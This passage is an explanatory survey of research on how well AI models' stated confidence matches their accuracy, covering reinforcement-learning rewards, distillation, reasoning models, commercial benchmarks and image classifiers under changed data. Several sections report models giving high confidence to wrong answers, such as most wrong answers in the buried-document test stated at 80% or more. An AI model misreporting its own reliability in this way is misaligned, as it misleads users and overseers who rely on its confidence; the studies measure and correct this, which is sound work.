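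Over the five mathematics sets, DCPO had an ECE of 0.128, against 0.435 for stated confidence before training. Its accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. The Brier reward had a similar ECE of 0.139 but a lower accuracy of 56.5%. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

Ma and colleagues' theorem supporting DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO's reward uses absolute error, which is not strictly proper. Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time and cannot distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is 0.125 for three quarters of the responses and 0.625 for the rest, so reporting 0.125, half the true rate, minimizes the average absolute error. If the model is right three quarters of the time, the best report is 0.875. With squared error, the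 best report would be the true rate in both cases.

### Later trials on the same model

Other groups soon tested these rewards on Qwen3-8B. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared five confidence rewards, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested the Brier reward. The table gives results for stated confidence on mathematics. "Correctness only" means training with the plain 1-or-0 reward.

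| Study | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, correctness only | ECE before training | ECE, correctness only | ECE, Brier reward | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 5 sets | 46.4% | 57.4% | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues, 7 sets | 43.9% | 70.6% | 0.472 | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 8 sets | 59.3% | 64.2% | 0.344 | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
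| Lee and Lee, 6 sets | 55.6% | 66.6% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | not tested |

Training for correctness alone lowered ECE on mathematics in all four studies. In Fan and colleagues' trial, ECE fell because accuracy rose while the model's average confidence stayed about the same. Accuracy plus ECE comes to about 91% both before and after training, and that sum equals average confidence if the model was overconfident at every level. Leng and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with preference training.

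DCPO's advantage is less certain than its first results suggested. In the rerun by Fan and colleagues, it did no better on ECE than plain GRPO, and the Brier reward did better than both. The Brier reward also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly outside Ma and colleagues' experiment. The loss was 2.4 points for Fan and colleagues and 0.6 for Lee and Lee, and in the remaining study the Brier-trained model was a point more accurate than the one trained for correctness alone.

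On other kinds of question, training for correctness alone could make calibration worse. Lee and Lee tested their mathematics-trained model on trivia, science and multi-step factual questions, where ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48 and accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2%. If the model remained overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from at most 85% to about 95%. In *On the Pitfalls*, ECE on eight non-mathematical datasets rose from 0.469 to 0.515. Ma and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar problems predicts this pattern.

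Calibration didn't always get worse, however. When Fan and colleagues tested a mathematics-trained model on programming, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.315 because accuracy improved there too. High confidence carries over to the new task either way, so whether calibration gets worse seems to depend on whether the new skill also carries over.

### Getting models to use the whole scale

All three of the newer papers propose improvements, and two of them start from the same problem, which is that models state only a few confidence values, nearly all of them high. *On the Pitfalls* reports that three off-the-shelf models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and that this concentration persisted through reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. During that training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

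The reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ is that value's expected reward and $J$ is the average reward, the push on the value's score inside the network (its logit, written $\eta_i$) is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A model that says "30%" once in a hundred responses therefore gets a push toward that value of at most 0.01, however good the value would be. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result. It then balances the examples so that all confidence levels appear equally often. CalibSFT uses wrong responses only to train the stated confidence, so the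 model doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning.

Starting from this stage improved ECE and AUROC on mathematics for all five confidence rewards. With the Brier reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. With DCPO, ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.104.

Fan and colleagues blame writing the confidence out as text. Each stated number is a random sample, and the randomness adds its variance to the squared error. Sampling also prevents training from adjusting the number directly, since the method can only reward or penalize whichever number came up. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and computes confidence as the probability of one token divided by the combined probability of both. Training then uses a squared error to move this figure directly toward its target. In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached an ECE of 0.094 with 75.3% accuracy, better than any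 rival in their comparison.

In a side experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues replaced each confidence stated by the plain GRPO model with the average implied by the probabilities of its digits, without any retraining. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864, slightly above the figure for DCPO's stated confidences. So the GRPO model had a good deal of information about which answers were right, but much of it was lost when the model stated a single number. ECE hardly changed, at 0.192 against 0.199, so the level of confidence was still wrong.

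In Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, the model gives one confidence for its answer and another for the reasoning that led to it. RL-ARC adds two penalties to the Brier reward, one for right answers when the two confidences differ and one for wrong answers when confidence in the reasoning is high. ECE on mathematics was 0.15, against 0.16 for the Brier reward alone. The difference was larger on unfamiliar questions, 0.17 against 0.22.

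The added penalty makes the model cautious by design. Suppose both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model has a 50% chance of being right. The best confidence to state in the answer is 40%, because lowering both numbers reduces the penalties by more than it worsens the Brier score. This caution helps on questions where models are overconfident, which may explain much of RL-ARC's advantage there, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

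### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

Developers also improve reasoning by distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes a response and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, examined a form in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution.

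Such a teacher's confidence is justified because it is given the solution. The student learns to express the same confidence but has to answer without the solution. Zhang and colleagues show that, on average, the teacher is more likely to succeed than the student whenever the extra information helps, so a student that copies the teacher's confidence is overconfident.

The paper tested two versions of the method, SDFT and SDPO, on two models with science questions and tasks that require software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap narrowed from 58.7 points to 48.1. The paper's text reports that distillation widened this gap, but in its table the gap narrowed in all eight comparisons.

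Distillation damaged ranking in one case. On the tool tasks, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen3-8B after SDFT. Ties count as failures in this measure, and with average confidence at 99.6%, nearly every answer had the same confidence. Greater size did not help, as average confidence after SDFT stayed close to 100% across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, regardless of accuracy.

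Zhang and colleagues' correction, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaces the confidence number in the training text with the student's own success rate on that question. On the tool tasks, this reduced the gap between Qwen3-8B's average confidence and its accuracy from 32 points to less than one. ECE was still 0.228, so overconfident and underconfident answers were largely cancelling out in the average.

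### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure.

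Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of the GLM-4 model was right less often than the ordinary one (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to what reasoning models write before they answer, such as trying alternatives and backtracking to earlier steps. When they cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence, calibration improved steadily with the amount of reasoning, but ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing the alternatives and the backtracking from the text made calibration significantly worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when worked examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

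This is good evidence that extended reasoning improves stated confidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training reward, because the study compares finished models whose developers had trained them in several different ways. The best comparison would be Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. But the published tables give Qwen3's thinking mode exactly the same figures as another model, QwQ, on every question set, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

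The findings conflict less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues switched thinking off and tested how a reward for correctness affects confidence, whereas Yoon and colleagues studied what happens when a model considers alternatives before stating its confidence. A reward that ignores confidence could still teach a model to reason at length, and that reasoning could help it judge its answer better.

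A controlled comparison of training methods also found some evidence in favour of reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions, one trained with GRPO, and one learned by on-policy distillation from the larger model.

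Li and colleagues' confidence score measures how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on its preferred next token. The score isn't a probability and has no fixed upper limit, so the study tests ranking rather than calibration. They tested whether the score at the first token predicted which problems the model would solve. They also averaged the score over each complete solution, and compared a majority vote among all the sampled solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%.

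| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Larger model's solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the GRPO model gained much from using its confidence over whole solutions. For the other two trained models, a vote among the most confident solutions was worse than a vote among all solutions. In the distilled model, confidence late in a solution could be higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

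Before reasoning, the GRPO model had the worst AUROC of the four, 0.320, which means it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. That score is based on a single token, so it may reflect how the model usually opens a solution more than how difficult it judges the problem to be. Li and colleagues found that its confidence became informative only after it had committed to an approach. Scoring only the reliable part of each solution raised the accuracy of the vote among the most confident 10% slightly further, to 63.3%.

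The gain from confidence over whole solutions is also uneven across the four question sets. More than half of the average improvement comes from AIME 2025, another exam with only 30 problems. On AMC 2023, a competition with easier problems, the GRPO model's accuracy was 87.0% with either vote.

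## What commercial models said about their own confidence in 2026

The experiments on reasoning training used open models, which researchers could retrain and inspect. Most people use commercial models, whose makers rarely release the base model or the details of post-training, so outsiders can usually only ask the finished model how sure it is and check its answers. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that the same model could look well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on another.

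### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench from 200 four-option questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 of each kind:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
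- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a certain street kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered every question three times. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

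The table gives the published averages. The last column adds the Brier score of a constant forecast at the model's own accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
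| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
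| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the baseline for calibrated guessing. The constant forecast is a fairer comparison because it accounts for how often each model was right. Twelve of the fifteen models clearly beat it, including Claude Opus 4.1, which did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched its constant forecast, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. So most of the models' stated confidence gave some information about which answers were right.

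Flash-Lite was the most extreme failure. Nearly all its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy had little to do with which one it gave. It scored worse than random guessing on all four kinds of question, including mathematics, which was easy for nearly every other model.

The volunteer's Brier score is nearly the same as those of the two best models, whose scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 from run to run. However, one person is a weak basis for comparison, and the published figures for that person are inconsistent. Accuracies of 88%, 92%, 56% and 28% on four equal groups of questions average 66%, not the 70.5% in the table.

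On the "unknowable" questions, stronger models mostly gave 25% confidence, as the prompt suggested, but picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. Some of the answers must therefore have been guessable, perhaps because one colour is more common for kiosks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence, which they consider a safer fault than overconfidence.

### Size, age and reasoning effort

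Within each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score. Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet at every release, Gemini Pro beat the smaller Gemini models, and GPT-5 at standard effort beat Mini and Nano.

Part of that advantage comes from higher accuracy, which also lowers a Brier score. The pattern is less regular for ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 had a worse ECE (0.141) than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (0.110). Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 Nano was slightly better than GPT-5 Mini, but both differences are small enough to be noise.

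Newer models weren't always better. Flash-Lite came out later than both Gemini 2.5 models and did far worse than either. But it is the light version of its generation, so its smaller size may have outweighed any gain from being newer. Among the Claude models, where successive releases in the same line can be compared, the Brier score fell every time, from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 for Opus and from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 for Sonnet.

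GPT-5 provides the cleanest comparison in the study because users can set it to low, standard or high reasoning effort without changing the model's size or training. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but did not improve further at high, where it was 0.121. ECE barely moved, from 0.078 to 0.067 to 0.076, with run-to-run variation of 0.010 to 0.027. These results only weakly support Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning before stating a confidence improves it. At low effort, GPT-5 scored worse than both smaller models in its family, so a user's settings can matter as much as the choice of model.

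Refusals make the OpenAI results harder to interpret. Some models declined to quote copyrighted books in the word-lookup questions, and GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. The scoring rule treats a refusal as a random guess made with 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875. A model that would have given a confident wrong answer therefore scores better by refusing.

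With only 200 questions, the choice of questions alone could shift a Brier score of 0.10 by as much as 0.02, and the repeat runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

### Searching for answers in documents

ConfidenceBench asks short, standalone questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tests something closer to office work. Sánchez wrote a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes, and 41 questions that each require linking two to five facts from the documents. A typical question asks whether a fund's rules allow it to buy more of an asset. Answering it requires finding the version of the rules in force on the right date, the relevant clause and the fund's current value.

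Six models, each from a different company, searched the folder with ordinary software tools and returned an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had relied on. Each model tried every question three times in two conditions. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition, and everything, including irrelevant files, in the buried condition.

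Sánchez also ran a short quiz in which the model reads values from pictures of charts. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy for all three tests. The averages for the two document tests combine his published confidence bins and leave out 14 buried answers, all wrong, that had no stated confidence.

| Model | Clean: accuracy | Clean: confidence | Buried: accuracy | Buried: confidence | Charts: accuracy | Charts: confidence |
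|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 98.5% | 78.9% | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 91.8% | 80.5% | 88.2% | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 91.5% | 81.1% | 88.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 92.4% | 74.0% | 85.1% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 99.9% | 72.8% | 93.8% | 84.3% | 97.8% |
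| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 95.6% | 74.0% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 93.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for each of its 123 clean answers. It was about 98% on all three tests, while accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on charts but overconfident by 16 to 19 points on documents, because the document questions were harder and its confidence stayed the same.

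Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy on documents, and it used more of the confidence scale. In the clean condition, it was right on 95% of the answers to which it gave 90% confidence or more, and on 65% of those to which it gave 80% to 89%. But its average confidence also stayed near 90% on every test, which left it about eight points underconfident on charts. GLM-5.3 was as well calibrated as Fable 5 on the documents.

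Burying the evidence lowered every model's accuracy, by between 4 and 18 points on Sánchez's full count. Most models also became less confident, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy, so the gap between the two widened by 3 to 8 points for all six. The models also made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. Fable 5 used up its search allowance on 55% of the questions with buried evidence and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20%, after which they had to answer with what they had found. Those forced answers were right 72% of the time for Fable 5 and 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

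Of the 167 wrong answers in the buried condition, 120 came with a confidence of 80% or more. No model declined to answer.

These figures probably overstate the overconfidence, because the program that marked the answers was too strict. It looked for the expected text inside the model's answer, so "$8.4M" could count as wrong where the key said "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 of roughly 1,470 marks, all from wrong to right. Under a broader provisional re-marking, the share of wrong answers given at 80% confidence or more fell from 72% to about half. Sánchez also found two questions that contradicted their own source documents. Without them, burying the evidence lowered accuracy by clearly more than chance only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

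### How one model can pass one test and fail another

Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. Its accuracy on the clean documents was similar, at 85% against 83%, but it gave nearly every answer 100% confidence. That works out to a Brier score of about 0.147, worse than the 0.126 it would have got by giving every answer 85%.

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on distillation, also found commercial models overconfident. They compared average confidence with accuracy on science questions, such as which of four molecules is the right starting material for a given product. Almost all the models, including those from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and large open ones, stated confidence well above their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", but a comparison of finished products doesn't establish a scaling law. It does show that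 high capability doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence.

The kinds of question explain much of the difference. Half of the questions in ConfidenceBench look hard to answer from memory, or impossible. A model can tell from the wording that it can't know the colour of a kiosk, and the correct response, 25%, is in the prompt. With a question about chemistry or a folder of documents, nothing in the wording shows that the model is likely to be wrong, so it has to work out an answer and then judge whether it made a mistake.

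An invented example shows how much a model can achieve with the easier skill. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on the 50 unknowable questions and 100% on the other 150. It guesses 21 of the unknowable ones correctly and gets 143 of the others right.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{21 \times 0.75^2 + 29 \times 0.25^2 + 7 \times 1^2}{200} \approx 0.103$$

Its accuracy is 82% and its ECE is 0.078. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, with 83% accuracy and an ECE of 0.086. On a test where every question looks answerable, the invented model would report 100% confidence every time, and Gemini did almost exactly that with the clean documents.

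This doesn't prove that Gemini works that way, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues show detailed confidence distributions only for Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite, but its behaviour on the buried documents is consistent with it. Gemini gave less than 90% confidence to only 11 answers, 10 of which were wrong, and 90% or more to 103, of which 21 were wrong. So it does lower its confidence when a search has plainly failed, but it still gives 90% or more to most of its wrong answers.

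The prompts differ as well. ConfidenceBench explains what 25, 50 and 100 mean and shows 75 in its sample answer. Zhang and colleagues used a science prompt that asks for a confidence level between 0 and 1 without explaining the scale. Sánchez asked for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer. Nobody has run the same questions with all three prompts, so it is unknown how much the wording affected the results.

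The choice of score also matters because a Brier score, unlike a comparison of average confidence with average accuracy, rewards a model for separating the questions it can answer from those it can't.

### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested this dependence on difficulty directly. Its eleven models are older, from 2024 and 2025, but the study is much larger than the others, with about 6,300 questions in six sets after cleaning. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. The table averages their published results over the eleven models.

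| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% |
| SAT reading passages | 94% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. The paper's headline figures are 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the six sets equally gives 80% and 73%, a similar gap.

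LifeEval isolates the effect of difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true chance comes from US government life tables. For the one-year range, average stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance was under 10%. For the 20-year range, average stated confidence was 81%, while the true chance was 92%.

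The researchers then measured how much each model's overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. On their scale, 0 means confidence follows difficulty exactly, and a value near 1 means it hardly responds. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it stated much the same confidence however narrow the target was. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six ordinary chat models 0.73. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

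Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in almost none of those from the Claude models. The hard-easy effect remained without any of the suspect answers, but three of the five reasoning models then had fewer than 50 answers each.

Reasoning also did not help everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the five, gave an average confidence of 96% to the supplied answers in HaluEval, though only 52% of them were correct. OpenAI's o3 gave the same answers an average confidence of 54%.

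### Size or training recipe

None of these studies can show why one product is better calibrated than another. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet may differ in training data, post-training and default settings as well as in size, and each new release may change all of these together. The sizes are also uncertain. Sánchez collected reported and rumoured parameter counts for his six models but left them out of the paper because nobody had independently verified them.

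Pythia and Qwen3 allowed a direct test of size because their developers published whole families of models. The commercial results support only the looser claim that the larger product in a generation usually gives more useful confidence figures. Only the comparison of GPT-5's effort settings holds the model fixed, and the effect was modest. The studies also can't show whether post-training harmed the commercial models' calibration, because that requires comparing them with their base models.

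Developers could test whether calibration improves with size and survives post-training, since they know their models' sizes and have the base models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3) for calibration results. Each report covers dozens of ability and safety tests, but none includes calibration results. The researchers present their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

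They still name OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which includes calibration diagrams from before and after post-training, as the exception. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score beside the main one, and that reviewers treat a missing calibration score as they would missing training settings.

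## Changed data: image classifiers and transferred corrections

Even if every model report included a calibration score, the score would apply only to the questions the developer tested. But the last step of the argument about capable agents assumes that calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions.

### Why calibration depends on the data

The model in an earlier example gave 70% confidence to every question in an equal mix of easy and hard ones. It got 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, so it was calibrated overall. If a user then asks only hard questions, the model is overconfident by 20 points, although the model itself has not changed.

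Someone who knows the new mix can correct for it. If 80% of the new questions are hard, accuracy will be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, so every confidence of 70% should become 58%. This method, called importance weighting, weights the marked questions so that each kind counts in proportion to its share of the new data. It works only if the old data include every kind of question that appears in the new data.

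A model that gave 90% confidence to easy questions and 50% to hard ones, and was right that often on each, would stay calibrated on any mix of the two. More capable models may make finer distinctions of this kind, which is a reason to hope that their calibration holds up better when the data changes.

But a change in base rates defeats even a model that draws every distinction the data allow. Suppose a system screens scans in a clinic where half the patients have a disease. A certain shadow appears in 40% of the sick patients' scans and 10% of the healthy ones'. Of 1,000 patients, 200 sick and 50 healthy people have the shadow, so the system correctly gives 80% whenever it sees one. In a second clinic, only one fifth of the patients have the disease. Now 80 sick and 80 healthy people have the shadow, and the right figure is 50%. In general, if the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a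 calibrated probability $p$ should become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example, this is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so $p'$ is 50%.

This formula assumes that the disease looks the same in both clinics. No correction is guaranteed to work without some assumption of that kind. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with two imagined worlds where the new questions look identical, but 25% of the answers are right in one world and 75% in the other. A procedure that has marked answers only from the old data must give the same confidence in both worlds, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them.

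The proof applies to any procedure, however intelligent. A more capable system could be better at judging what has stayed the same when the subject, the source of the data or the date changes, but whether it is better is an empirical question.

### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2021

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the category it chooses.

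In 2017, larger networks appeared to be worse calibrated even on familiar data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, an older design with 5 layers, had an ECE of 0.049. ResNet, a newer design with 110 layers, was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165, with confidence well above its accuracy. The designs differ in more than size, but ECE also grew substantially when the researchers made one kind of ResNet deeper or wider.

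Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly. After that, it can lower its log loss only by becoming more confident, and a larger network can do this to a greater extent. Near-total confidence matches the network's accuracy on the training images but is too high for new ones. In one training run, log loss on new images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

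Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, where they trained two image classifiers and tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on science questions. In all three cases, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues easily corrected the large ResNet's miscalibration by fitting a single temperature on held-out images, which reduced its ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. But they assumed that the held-out and test images came from the same distribution.

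Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000, then tested them on distorted images. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method the researchers used to estimate confidence. A temperature fitted on ordinary images gave a low ECE under mild distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew. The researchers also tested a network that predicted whether people would click on advertisements, and simulated changed data by randomly replacing some of its input features. In that test, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

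The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The researchers used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. An ensemble has more parameters than one network, so they also tested a single network with twice as many filters to see whether size alone explained the gain. Under medium and strong distortion, the bigger network was no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original. This is the most direct test in these image studies of whether size helps on changed data, but doubling the filters is a small change compared with the range of sizes among language models.

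Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that recent image models were well calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images. Among the best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets rely. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured an ECE of 0.038 on ImageNet for one Vision Transformer, lower than the 0.055 and 0.063 that Guo and colleagues had found for their two ImageNet networks with a slightly different choice of bins.

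Minderer and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of pretraining (earlier training on a larger image set) did not fully explain the differences between families of models, and that architecture was a major factor. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists BiT, which is built from ResNets, among the accurate and well-calibrated families, so the ResNet design does not by itself make a model overconfident.

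### Newer models that are underconfident

Hekler and colleagues compared three older models (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038.

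On changed data, the newer models did better than the older ones:

- **Distorted images.** As 19 kinds of distortion grew stronger, ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones.
- **New photographs.** ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 later photographs collected in the same way as the originals. Compared with ordinary ImageNet, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.
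- **Adversarial images.** ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet. The older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same.

Part of this comes from two errors cancelling out. Unfamiliar images raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which worsens calibration if the model is already overconfident and improves it if the model is underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on ordinary images was about 77%. If its accuracy then fell to 77% on harder images while its average confidence stayed the same, the two would match, even though the model had not adjusted for the difficulty. On ImageNet-V2, ECE changed by roughly as much in the newer models as in the older ones, but in the opposite direction.

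The newer models also seem to have some real robustness. After Hekler and colleagues removed most of the underconfidence with corrections fitted on ordinary images, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones on severely changed images. But the corrections sometimes made calibration worse. A single temperature cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it made the model's calibration worse on ImageNet-A. For EVA, the temperature raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion.

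The study doesn't test the effect of size, since most of its models are the "base" or "small" versions of their designs. The researchers also retrained ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ResNet and the Vision Transformer on medical images, including about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, and then distorted the skin pictures. This time ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including the two newer ones. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training rather than the architecture, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images.

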